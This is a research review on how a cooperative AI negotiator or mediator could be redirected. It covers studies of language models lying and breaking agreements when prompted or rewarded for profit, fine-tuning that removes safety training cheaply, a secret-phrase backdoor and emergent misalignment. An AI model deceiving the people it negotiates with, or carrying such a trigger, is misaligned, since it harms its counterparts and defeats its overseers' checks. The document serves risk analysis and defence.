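The agents that bargained harder still closed about 95% of their negotiations, so asking for more rarely lost them a deal. This depended on their opponents, which were other language models that rarely walked away. People closed only 73.5% of their negotiations, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't test the new prompts against people. Aggressive instructions made no detectable difference in a marketplace trial that Anthropic ran.

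The instruction to bargain harder didn't mention lying or breaking promises, but agents who received it deceived others in 30.3% of negotiations and kept 63.9% of their agreements, compared with 21.1% and 70.6% before. When agents were instead told to stick with one partner, deception fell to 7.4% and they kept 77.0% of their agreements. Asking a model for a modest change in aim may therefore also change how honest it is.

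These results are weaker evidence of redirection than they might appear, because the agents were trying to beat one another from the start and the added instructions changed only their tactics. The results do show that, at least in a game, added instructions alone can make a model deceive people it is cooperating with. O'Neill and colleagues warn that models lied and betrayed others in this setting even though they would have refused a direct request to do so.

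GPT-5.2 was one of the six models in the game. The team reports deception rates averaged across models. If each model took part in about the same number of negotiations, GPT-5.2 could have stayed honest only if the other five deceived in almost all of theirs. So in at least some games it probably followed the instruction to deceive, even though it usually refused to promote conspiracy theories. Its refusals may depend a lot on whether a request looks harmful.

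### Why an instruction can change the aim without adding skill

A prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has, so telling a poor negotiator to be ruthless doesn't teach it which concessions to demand. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 received the same roles as GPT-4 but failed to turn them into suitable proposals. It also often offered deals below its own minimum and revealed its secret scores. In a separate reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters struggled to follow the game's format or respond coherently.

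The car sales in Cosentino and colleagues' study show a lack of bargaining skill in more detail. When sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred, the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from the price when buyers gave up theirs, so the sellers got almost nothing for their concession. When only one side knew the other's priorities, the informed side tended to make the concessions that gained it the least. Telling such a seller to maximise profit would give it a stronger reason to bargain well, but might not make it better at bargaining.

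*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) shows a similar difference in the opposite direction. It tested language models that made contracts to maximise their own payoffs and could then break them. The models broke agreements much less often when told not to, or when told that they would deal with the same party again. Their payoffs also fell, because much of their advantage had come from breaking agreements. Most other additions to the prompt had no significant effect, although models did respond to advice to include clauses for different contingencies. An instruction can settle a simple choice such as whether to keep a promise, but writing a contract that serves one's interests takes skill.

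A prompt can still improve results by getting a model to use an ability it already has but underuses. The agents in *Cooperate to Compete*, for example, were already able to make more counteroffers than they did. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports substantial gains from prompting a buyer to work out what the seller believed at each stage. Cosentino and colleagues found no such benefit when they made agents pair each concession with a demand, so how much extra reasoning helps seems to depend on the model and on what it is prompted to think about.

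A single test with a new prompt can't establish how capable a redirected model would be. If the model does badly, it may lack the skill, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. An attacker can easily try hundreds of prompts and keep the best one.

### How much the models need to know about their targets

None of this requires a model of the particular person or agent on the other side. A persuader might use arguments that work on almost anyone, and a negotiator might just ask for more. In that case, redirection would reuse general social skill, and a developer couldn't prevent it by deleting what a mediator had learned about its users.

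Research on persuasion mostly suggests that general skill matters more than tailoring arguments to the listener. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that giving models information about the person they were talking to never improved persuasion by more than 1 percentage point. A prompt encouraging them to give plenty of facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than a basic prompt did. Other studies have found larger benefits from tailoring. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also cites large studies in which targeting added little to a strong general prompt.

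A wrong model of the target may be worse than none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations written by language models. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An attacker with a mediator's accurate records might therefore avoid some mistakes in tailoring, even if the records gave little advantage over a good general argument.

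Costello and colleagues' experiments can't separate the two explanations, because every participant talked to a model that had their reasons for believing and doubting the theory and could answer them directly. Giving the model another participant's description of the same theory would show how much this information helped. The team found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while political views, age and religiosity had no reliable association with how far people moved. An attacker could choose targets by a general trait like trust in AI without knowing much else about them.

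Modelling the other parties played a somewhat larger role in the negotiation experiments. Before any discussion, GPT-4 correctly guessed 61% of the other parties' preferred options from the description of the game, compared with 42% for GPT-3.5. Many of these guesses required only common sense, such as expecting an environmental group to favour environmental protection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues took GPT-4's best prompt and removed the instruction to infer others' preferences, the group's success rate fell from 81% to 60%.

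Carrasco Pollo and colleagues removed the same instruction from their two models' prompts, and success stayed at 55% and 90%. When they arranged the prompt differently, removing the instruction cut GPT-4o mini's success from 60% to 5% but had no effect on Qwen's. Models may infer preferences without being told to, so removing the instruction doesn't necessarily stop them from modeling the counterpart. These tests also used only agents that were willing to compromise, so they don't show how much the inferences would help a hostile one.

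The saboteur with a named victim is better evidence that a model can use its predictions about someone against them. It couldn't see the victim's scores, so it had to estimate what that party wanted in order to choose deals that hurt it in particular. In the main game, though, it could have based this estimate on the labour union's name and role, without learning anything from the conversation. The tactics in *Cooperate to Compete* relied even less on knowledge of a particular opponent. The researchers had noticed that the agents agreed too readily and wrote that observation into the prompt themselves.

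## Experiments that train negotiators for their own payoff

Further training might teach a model to bargain, which a prompt can't do. An attacker could have a cooperative negotiator practise and reinforce whatever gets it the highest payoff. Researchers have trained language models to increase their own payoff in several games and simulated markets. The results suggest how much skill this training adds and how it affects a model's honesty.

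### One game with three objectives

Liao and colleagues came closest to comparing cooperative and competitive training directly. They trained GPT-3.5 separately at λ = 1, 0 and −1 on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to itself and can score at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items it will take. If the two lists don't add up exactly to the available items, both players get nothing.

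The training method is filtered behaviour cloning. Two copies of the model play 500 games, which produces 1,000 records, one for each player in each game. The program keeps the records with above-average rewards and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. The new model then plays another 500 games, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

| Objective | Partner | Average score before | Average score after |
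|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | People | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Self-interested (λ = 0) | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Self-interested (λ = 0) | People | 0.8 | 4.9 |

The cooperative scores are higher partly because they are the sum of both players' points. When the model plays a copy of itself, the best possible average is 15 at λ = 1 and 7.5 at λ = 0. Without training, GPT-4 scored 8.8 at λ = 1 and 4.3 at λ = 0, so after ten rounds of training GPT-3.5 outscored a much stronger model.

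Most of this improvement came from completing more games rather than bargaining better. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or contradicted itself. After training, it did so in 91.0% of cooperative games and 96.4% of self-interested ones. Dividing the average self-interested score by the agreement rate gives about 6 points per completed game both before and after training. In self-interested games with people, scores had almost no correlation with the amount of training (−0.04) once Liao and colleagues excluded failed games. They conclude that the model mainly learned to follow the rules and reach agreements, and learned little strategy.

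Most of what the cooperative version learned is still useful if someone redirects it to another objective, because a selfish player also has to submit valid lists and avoid making up items. However, cooperative copies often told each other exactly what every item was worth to them, and a redirected model that kept doing this would be easy to exploit. Conversations between cooperative copies also grew longer over training, while those between self-interested copies grew shorter.

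Liao and colleagues do not report testing a model at a different λ from the one used in training, so it is unclear which effect would be larger. They already had the trained models and the instructions for each objective, so a basic test would have required only more games.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 successful games between people was an easy way to train the self-interested version. It raised the model's score to 5.3 against a copy of itself and 4.8 against people, nearly as high as ten rounds of self-play did. An attacker with a few hundred records of ordinary bargaining might be able to skip self-play.

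Training at λ = −1 failed. The copies became better at agreeing with each other but did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary games they failed to reach agreement with people about 95% of the time. The copies had learned to list the items that the other player should receive. Suppose one player is supposed to get the books and the other the hats. When two copies play, each lists the other's items, so the lists still add up. When a copy plays a person who is supposed to get the hats, both list the hats and the deal fails.

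This is weak evidence that strictly competitive negotiation is hard to learn. GPT-3.5 reached so few valid agreements at the start that the program had little good play to select, and the team had to keep agreements that scored zero to have enough data. A model that could already play the game properly would not have this problem.

### A buyer that learns to open low

More capable models can learn to bargain harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from a fixed copy of the same model. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost. If they agree, the buyer's reward is

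(budget − price) / |budget − cost|,

so when a worthwhile deal exists, the buyer gets 1 for paying only the seller's cost and 0 for paying its whole budget. It gets 0 if talks fail and −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format. The training set contained 802 products.

The untrained buyer usually opened with an offer very close to its budget, which left it almost nothing to gain. Over the first 12 training iterations it learned to open much lower. Between iterations 12 and 20 it went too far, and more negotiations ended without a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute its recovery through iteration 60 to better concessions and more persuasive messages. They report that the trained buyer captured more of the available gain than models over ten times its size, and that it also did well against stronger sellers and hostile ones it hadn't met in training.

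The contrast with GPT-3.5 probably comes from the models' different starting points. GPT-3.5 gained most by learning to finish the game, whereas the Qwen3 model's obvious weakness was its generous opening offer. The car-buying experiments did not settle whether language models concede too much from lack of skill or from a habit of accommodating people. In this case, a few dozen iterations removed at least one accommodating habit.

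Training can also make a negotiator too eager to close deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that two stages of training conflicted. Imitating good examples made models selective about which deals to accept, while reinforcement learning during live play biased them towards closing deals. Someone who retrained a mediator to maximise profit might therefore have to correct for side effects like this.

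### Misleading messages that earn nothing on average

A negotiator can bargain hard without being dishonest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured profit and honesty separately. Its agents trade groceries such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The buyer's highest acceptable price is always above the seller's lowest, so a deal can always benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both sides send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

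The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2 then read each conversation, with both limits in view, and rated the agents from 0 to 4:

| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its limit | Ignores or questions everything |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages but is sceptical |
| 2 | Withholds damaging information | Evaluates claims critically |
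| 3 | Is fairly open but pursues its own interest | Tends to trust without pushing back |
| 4 | Helps the other side at its own expense | Trusts at its own expense |

Five models that had not been trained to maximise profit in this game, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, played 320 negotiations each. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26, so the models still misled their partners. The uninformed side scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity.

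Yet the informed side captured only 28% to 42% of the available gain, although game theory predicts that it should get most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side conceded towards the other side's opening offers, and that its misleading claims weren't credible enough to change the price. Cosentino and colleagues found the same disadvantage in their car sales, so this weakness doesn't seem to be limited to one game or one family of models.

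An individual lie could still increase a negotiator's profit. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed that it couldn't sell a loaf of bread for less than $2.30. Its true minimum was $1.32, and the buyer's maximum was $2.64. They traded at $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of their combined gain.

### Rewarding profit alone

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The reward was the agent's share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal. The reward had no term for honesty, though a small penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

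They trained a buyer against a fixed, untrained seller, and a seller against a fixed, untrained buyer. In each case, the trained side knew both sides' limits. They did this with each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. The table shows the changes relative to the untrained model, with price and payoff measured as shares of the available gain.

| Trained agent | Change in price | Change in its payoff | Change in its honesty |
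|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller was the most aggressive, pushing the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The buyer's average payoff fell from 0.63 to −0.03, so buyers would on average have done better to walk away. But the seller's rate of agreement also fell by 28 percentage points, so its own payoff rose by less than the GRPO seller's even though it charged more.

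The buyer in this experiment was unusually easy to exploit. Any program that compared offers with its own limit would have rejected trades at a loss. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that training can change a negotiator's behaviour than that the trained negotiator could take as much from a careful person.

The fall in honesty is also harder to interpret than the fall in the buyer's payoff. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare two negotiations over a bag of salt for which the buyer could pay up to $6.17. The untrained seller asked for $5.50 and a trained one for $7.00, but both sent bland messages about finding a fair price. GPT-5.2 rated the untrained seller's honesty 2 and the trained seller's 0. The ratings cover whole conversations, so a later message may have contained a lie, but the trained model's opening message didn't. Some of the measured dishonesty may reflect friendly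 words accompanying an unreasonable price. This still matters to the buyer, but a monitor that checked only for false statements would probably miss it.

Part of the effect also depends on the team's usual practice of converting rewards into ranks, from worst to best, within each group of attempts. Without this step, the CISPO buyer's loss of honesty halved to 0.18, while the GRPO buyer's changed only from 0.35 to 0.30. Both losses were still statistically significant, so the ranking step amplified the effect but did not create it.

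In a further experiment, one model learned both roles by playing against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, and the copies reached fewer deals. When only the buyer knew both limits, the two sides' combined payoff fell from 0.900 to 0.831 with CISPO. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

None of this training was expensive. Each step used 64 scenarios with 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 negotiations. A complete run took at most 24 hours on eight GH200 processors, or 192 processor-hours, which would cost less than $600 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The whole project, including failed and repeated runs, took about 3,000 processor-hours, so a first attempt might cost more than a run that uses settings someone else has worked out.

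### Competing for an audience

Some uses of a redirected planner would involve persuading many people at once. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing versions, and GPT-4o mini chose between them while playing 20 different characters. The models trained on 1,024 items per task and had instructions to be truthful.

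El and Zou tried two methods. The first fine-tuned the model to imitate the version the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. The second also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of both versions, which amounts to training a counterpart model inside the same network as the persuader.

Learning to predict the audience helped only a little. Against their untrained versions, the models trained to imitate winners averaged 3.17 percentage points above an even split in sales, and the models that also learned to predict the audience averaged 3.23. The corresponding figures were 3.29 and 3.96 in elections, and 4.13 and 4.97 on social media. A better model of the audience may matter more when the persuader can adapt to one person during a conversation, which these models couldn't do.

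Harmful content usually became more common. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with audience predictions.

| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
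| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Most of the absolute increases are small, even where the relative increases are large. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 15. A change that small could be chance. It also brought almost no commercial benefit, since Qwen's sales margin rose by only 0.08 points. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task even though its posts became more popular, so competition for an audience doesn't always reward falsehood.

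Human judges also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the same share as the simulated audience. El and Zou report this check only for sales, so it doesn't show that real voters or readers would reward the other changes.

### Practice without changing the weights

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model may still be able to improve it by trial and error. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent has a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and deadlines, while the client sees only what the agents claim. After a bidding session, an agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its instructions once. GPT-4o plays the client and checks the agents' claims against their profiles.

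Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any instruction about honesty, the models won 2–10% of contracts before rewriting their instructions and 20–48% afterwards. The share of an agent's turns containing deception rose from 36–64% to 48–78%.

The evidence is mixed for the paper's claim that deception is the winning strategy. Before they had learned anything, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, yet they nearly always lost. The large increase in wins must therefore be partly due to what they said or how they said it, not just to whether they lied. When the researchers steered the reflection towards honesty, Gemini won every contract.

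Even that result is ambiguous, because steering agents towards honesty lowered the share of deceptive turns without making the agents honest. Gemini and Kimi K2 averaged more than five false claims per session when steered towards honesty, compared with about 3.7 under neutral reflection. Deceptive strategies did transfer better. When agents took instructions developed in one scenario into nine others, Qwen3-Max won all nine with the deceptive version and about six with the honest one. A bidder can promise whatever the client wants in any industry, but an honest pitch has to fit the bidder's actual strengths.

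*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) optimised only the emotions a buyer expresses while haggling. Each strategy sets the chance of moving from each of seven emotions to each of the others, and before every message the program gives the language model a short instruction, such as to feel angry. The program tests a population of strategies, keeps and recombines the ones that save the most money in the fewest turns, and repeats the process. The study used 20 scenarios and every pairing of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

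Average savings rose from 11.4% of the seller's opening price after one generation to 41.7% after five, then levelled off. Among the sellers, GPT-5-mini tended to concede to anger and disgust, DeepSeek was more responsive to sadness and fear, and Gemini barely reacted to any fixed emotion, although the evolved sequences still won concessions from it. The program found these weaknesses without an explicit model of the seller. But Long and colleagues tested each strategy on the same opponents it had evolved against, so it is uncertain whether the strategy would work on a new one.

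EvoEmo also reports false product claims and invented deadlines, and attributes them to the optimisation. But the sellers used these tactics, and the program had optimised only the buyers. The sellers may have been reacting to the buyers' emotions or behaving as they would have anyway, so the paper is useful evidence about improving negotiators with few resources but poor evidence that a selfish reward causes deception.

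### When a selfish reward encourages lying

Models often deceive even without being trained for their own payoff, which makes any effect of that training harder to measure. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 announce what they would do in six repeated games and then act. The models broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, but only 6% in the second and less than 30% in later rounds. A model can therefore become more honest with experience without a change in its weights.

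The same happened in Deal or No Deal, where the share of GPT-3.5's messages that were false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6% as Liao and colleagues trained it for its own payoff. Many of the early ones were probably mistakes, but the category included lies about what an item was worth. Liao and colleagues note that Lewis and colleagues found the opposite in 2017, when self-play with a selfish reward in this game made a much smaller network more deceptive.

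The difference may depend on whether a false statement hurts the speaker. In Deal or No Deal, confusion about who gets what leaves both players with nothing, so even a selfish player benefits from accurate messages. A grocery seller loses nothing by exaggerating its costs unless the buyer walks away, and El and Zou's simulated audience had no product description to check a pitch against. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but if it is right, a mediator retrained for profit would be most likely to become deceptive where people can't check its claims.

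Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a reward for profit alone can reduce honesty. They compared trained and untrained agents on identical scenarios and found the effect in both buyers and sellers, with both algorithms. An attacker who rewards only profit can therefore produce a dishonest negotiator without intending to.

### Starting from a general model

All of these projects began with general-purpose language models, and none continued training a model that had first learned to cooperate in the same task. Developers had already trained the general-purpose models to be helpful, and before Liu and colleagues trained their buyer further, it gave away most of its budget in its opening offer. Making that buyer more selfish is a partial test of redirection, because an agreeable assistant differs from a mediator that has practised estimating what each party wants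 and finding deals that suit everyone.

Such practice could help or hinder the attacker, as could the learned shortcuts discussed earlier. If a mediator had stopped making tough offers altogether, reinforcement learning would have none to strengthen, and the attacker would need to supply examples or force the mediator to experiment. Liao and colleagues used 300 human games, which suggests that a modest set of examples might be enough.

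The test suggested for Dezfouli and colleagues' FAIR agent would also work here, with the general model as the comparison. But a clear head start for the cooperative negotiator would still leave some uncertainty about what had carried over, because fine-tuning a language model can change its predictions, its planning and its tendency to mislead all at once.

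## Experiments on what fine-tuning does to safety training

The negotiators trained for profit may have gained skill, lost restraint or both. Studies of safety training come closer to measuring restraint alone. Researchers take a model that refuses harmful requests, fine-tune it a little, then measure how often it complies.

### How little training it takes

In 2023, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through a hosted service, and anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned both models and gave them 330 instructions that broke the developers' usage policies. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of replies rated 5.

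| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Ordinary instructions and answers | 0.3% | 16.1% |

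Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The last two rows show results from fine-tuning on a popular dataset with no harmful purpose, so a company that fine-tuned a mediator on its own harmless records might accidentally weaken the mediator's safeguards. After this training, safety seemed to deteriorate more for replies about fraud and deception, economic harm, political campaigning and malware than for most others. Fraud and deception are also among the most likely misuses of a redirected negotiator.

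Both models are very old, but newer and larger ones have not done much better. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, by how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of these attacks. In a smaller trial, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

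Fine-tuning can also damage the abilities an attacker wants to use. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% limit and looked only for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that fine-tuning lowered the quality of replies by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. It also found that larger models refused more reliably but were more dangerous once their safeguards were removed. A developer who tests only the version that refuses will therefore learn little about what a redirected version could do.

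### Why so little training is enough

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the same models before that training. Their predictions differed most for the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a harmful reply and were much more alike further into it.

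Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers started its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching the model to start with such a phrase. Once the model does this reliably, it rarely begins a harmful reply, so the training gives it almost no practice at stopping partway through one.

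The same shortcut makes safety training easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 model on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four updates and 87.9% after six. The updates most changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of its replies.

This shallowness may come from the usual safety training methods and could be avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and that the effect lasted well beyond the opening. That should help against attacks that only get past the first words, although fine-tuning can alter later words as well. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through harmful replies, and read the model's internal activity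 there. The longer a harmful reply ran, the more clearly this activity distinguished it from a harmless one. Models may therefore still detect harm after they have stopped acting on it.

The other explanation is that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small networks to count certain letters in a string and then fine-tuned them to count a different one. Some networks appeared to lose the old ability, but their accuracy on the old task improved after the researchers removed just 5 to 15 neurons. Fine-tuning had made a small change, which the paper calls a "wrapper", on top of an ability that was still there.

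The team then took language models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and retrained them to write twists again. One of these models put twists in 12% of its stories at the start of retraining and 56% after 30 steps. A model that had never seen stories with twists also started at 12% but had reached only 31% after 30 steps. It later caught up, and after 3,000 steps it put twists in 81% of its stories, compared with 75% for the first model. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the team may have scored only about 16 stories each time. However, its measurements of training loss also show the hidden ability returning faster.

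A cooperative negotiator might work similarly. Its original training text would have included plenty of hard bargaining, and later training to accommodate people could be a thin layer on top. Liu and colleagues' buyer quickly gave up its generous opening offers, which is consistent with this explanation. However, a model can't recover an ability it never had. Jain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with larger updates sometimes changed the underlying ability, so long and intensive cooperative training might be harder to reverse than a brief adjustment.

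The account based on opening words is less useful for negotiators. A refusal happens at the start of a reply, but a negotiator can be cooperative or exploitative in any offer, concession or omission over a long conversation. Training a model to bargain fairly therefore may not be as shallow as training it to refuse.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

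Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, with the model getting much worse on some questions than on others. The researchers could partly predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning by examining its internal activity as it read the same test questions beforehand. The narrow training also shifted the model's activity in partly the same directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, which helps explain how the behaviour spread. The researchers tried different learning schedules but found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad damage.

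Emergent misalignment could help or hinder someone redirecting a mediator. A few examples of how to cheat sellers might be enough to make the mediator cheat buyers too. But the same mediator might also mislead its new owner or behave so badly that people notice. The grocery traders became less honest when rewarded for profit, but this is not a clear example of emergent misalignment, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured honesty in the same task that they trained.

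### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make safety training harder to remove, for instance by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning while they train the model. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on such defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but independent testers could overcome the best defences in several hundred steps.

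In their own tests, they applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. A published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called TAR did somewhat better, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any attack, that version scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from failing to use the requested answer format, but the model also got more questions wrong.

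Defences can help against a weak attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they had tuned kept the score below 0.82. Such defences could still help a company worried that customers might accidentally damage a mediator's safeguards, but they would not stop someone determined to remove them.

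### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable approach is to keep the model from ever learning certain things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents containing terms related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the target subjects and did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

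The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier defences had failed after several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on unrelated text undid some of those earlier defences, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

Still, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at the rental price of $3 per processor-hour assumed earlier. They argue that the training data would be the greater obstacle, because the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they took their text from cost more than $200,000 to make.

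The filter did not stop models from doing well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely prevented this. But none of the models, even those with both defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

Filtering out only part of the training text on a subject may do very little to reduce a model's ability in that subject. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. The two models may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the filter's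 effect.

### Keeping the weights private

A developer can avoid many of these attacks by not releasing the weights. Customers may still be able to change the model through a hosted fine-tuning service, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's screening flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. But hosts can intervene during training. When the researchers mixed in 100 examples of safe behaviour, the share of replies with the worst rating fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

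Testing a fine-tuned model can miss a hidden problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave mainly when a request contained a secret phrase. Its replies received the worst rating for 4.2% of ordinary requests and 63.3% of requests with the phrase. A host that tested only ordinary requests might have approved the model. The team told OpenAI about its findings before publication, so these rates show what was possible in 2023 and shouldn't be taken as estimates for current services. Hossain and colleagues cite more recent work on training data designed to evade hosted services' screening.

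A developer that keeps its weights private can still withdraw a service or repair its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that releasing weights is irreversible, and estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. Withholding a mediator's weights may therefore delay an attacker's access to similar general ability by only a few months. Withholding them could protect what the mediator has learned about particular people for much longer, because an attacker can't get that information from another company's open model.

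### A willing model may still lack the skill

Most of these experiments measure whether a model gives harmful answers to single requests, not whether it can plan against someone over several turns. The general test in *TamperBench* can show that an attack left a model's knowledge and reasoning mostly intact, but it doesn't involve another party.

Wallace and colleagues compare willingness and skill most clearly, although they studied biology and cybersecurity rather than negotiation. They simulated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and access to OpenAI's own training methods. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further on biology and cybersecurity tasks.

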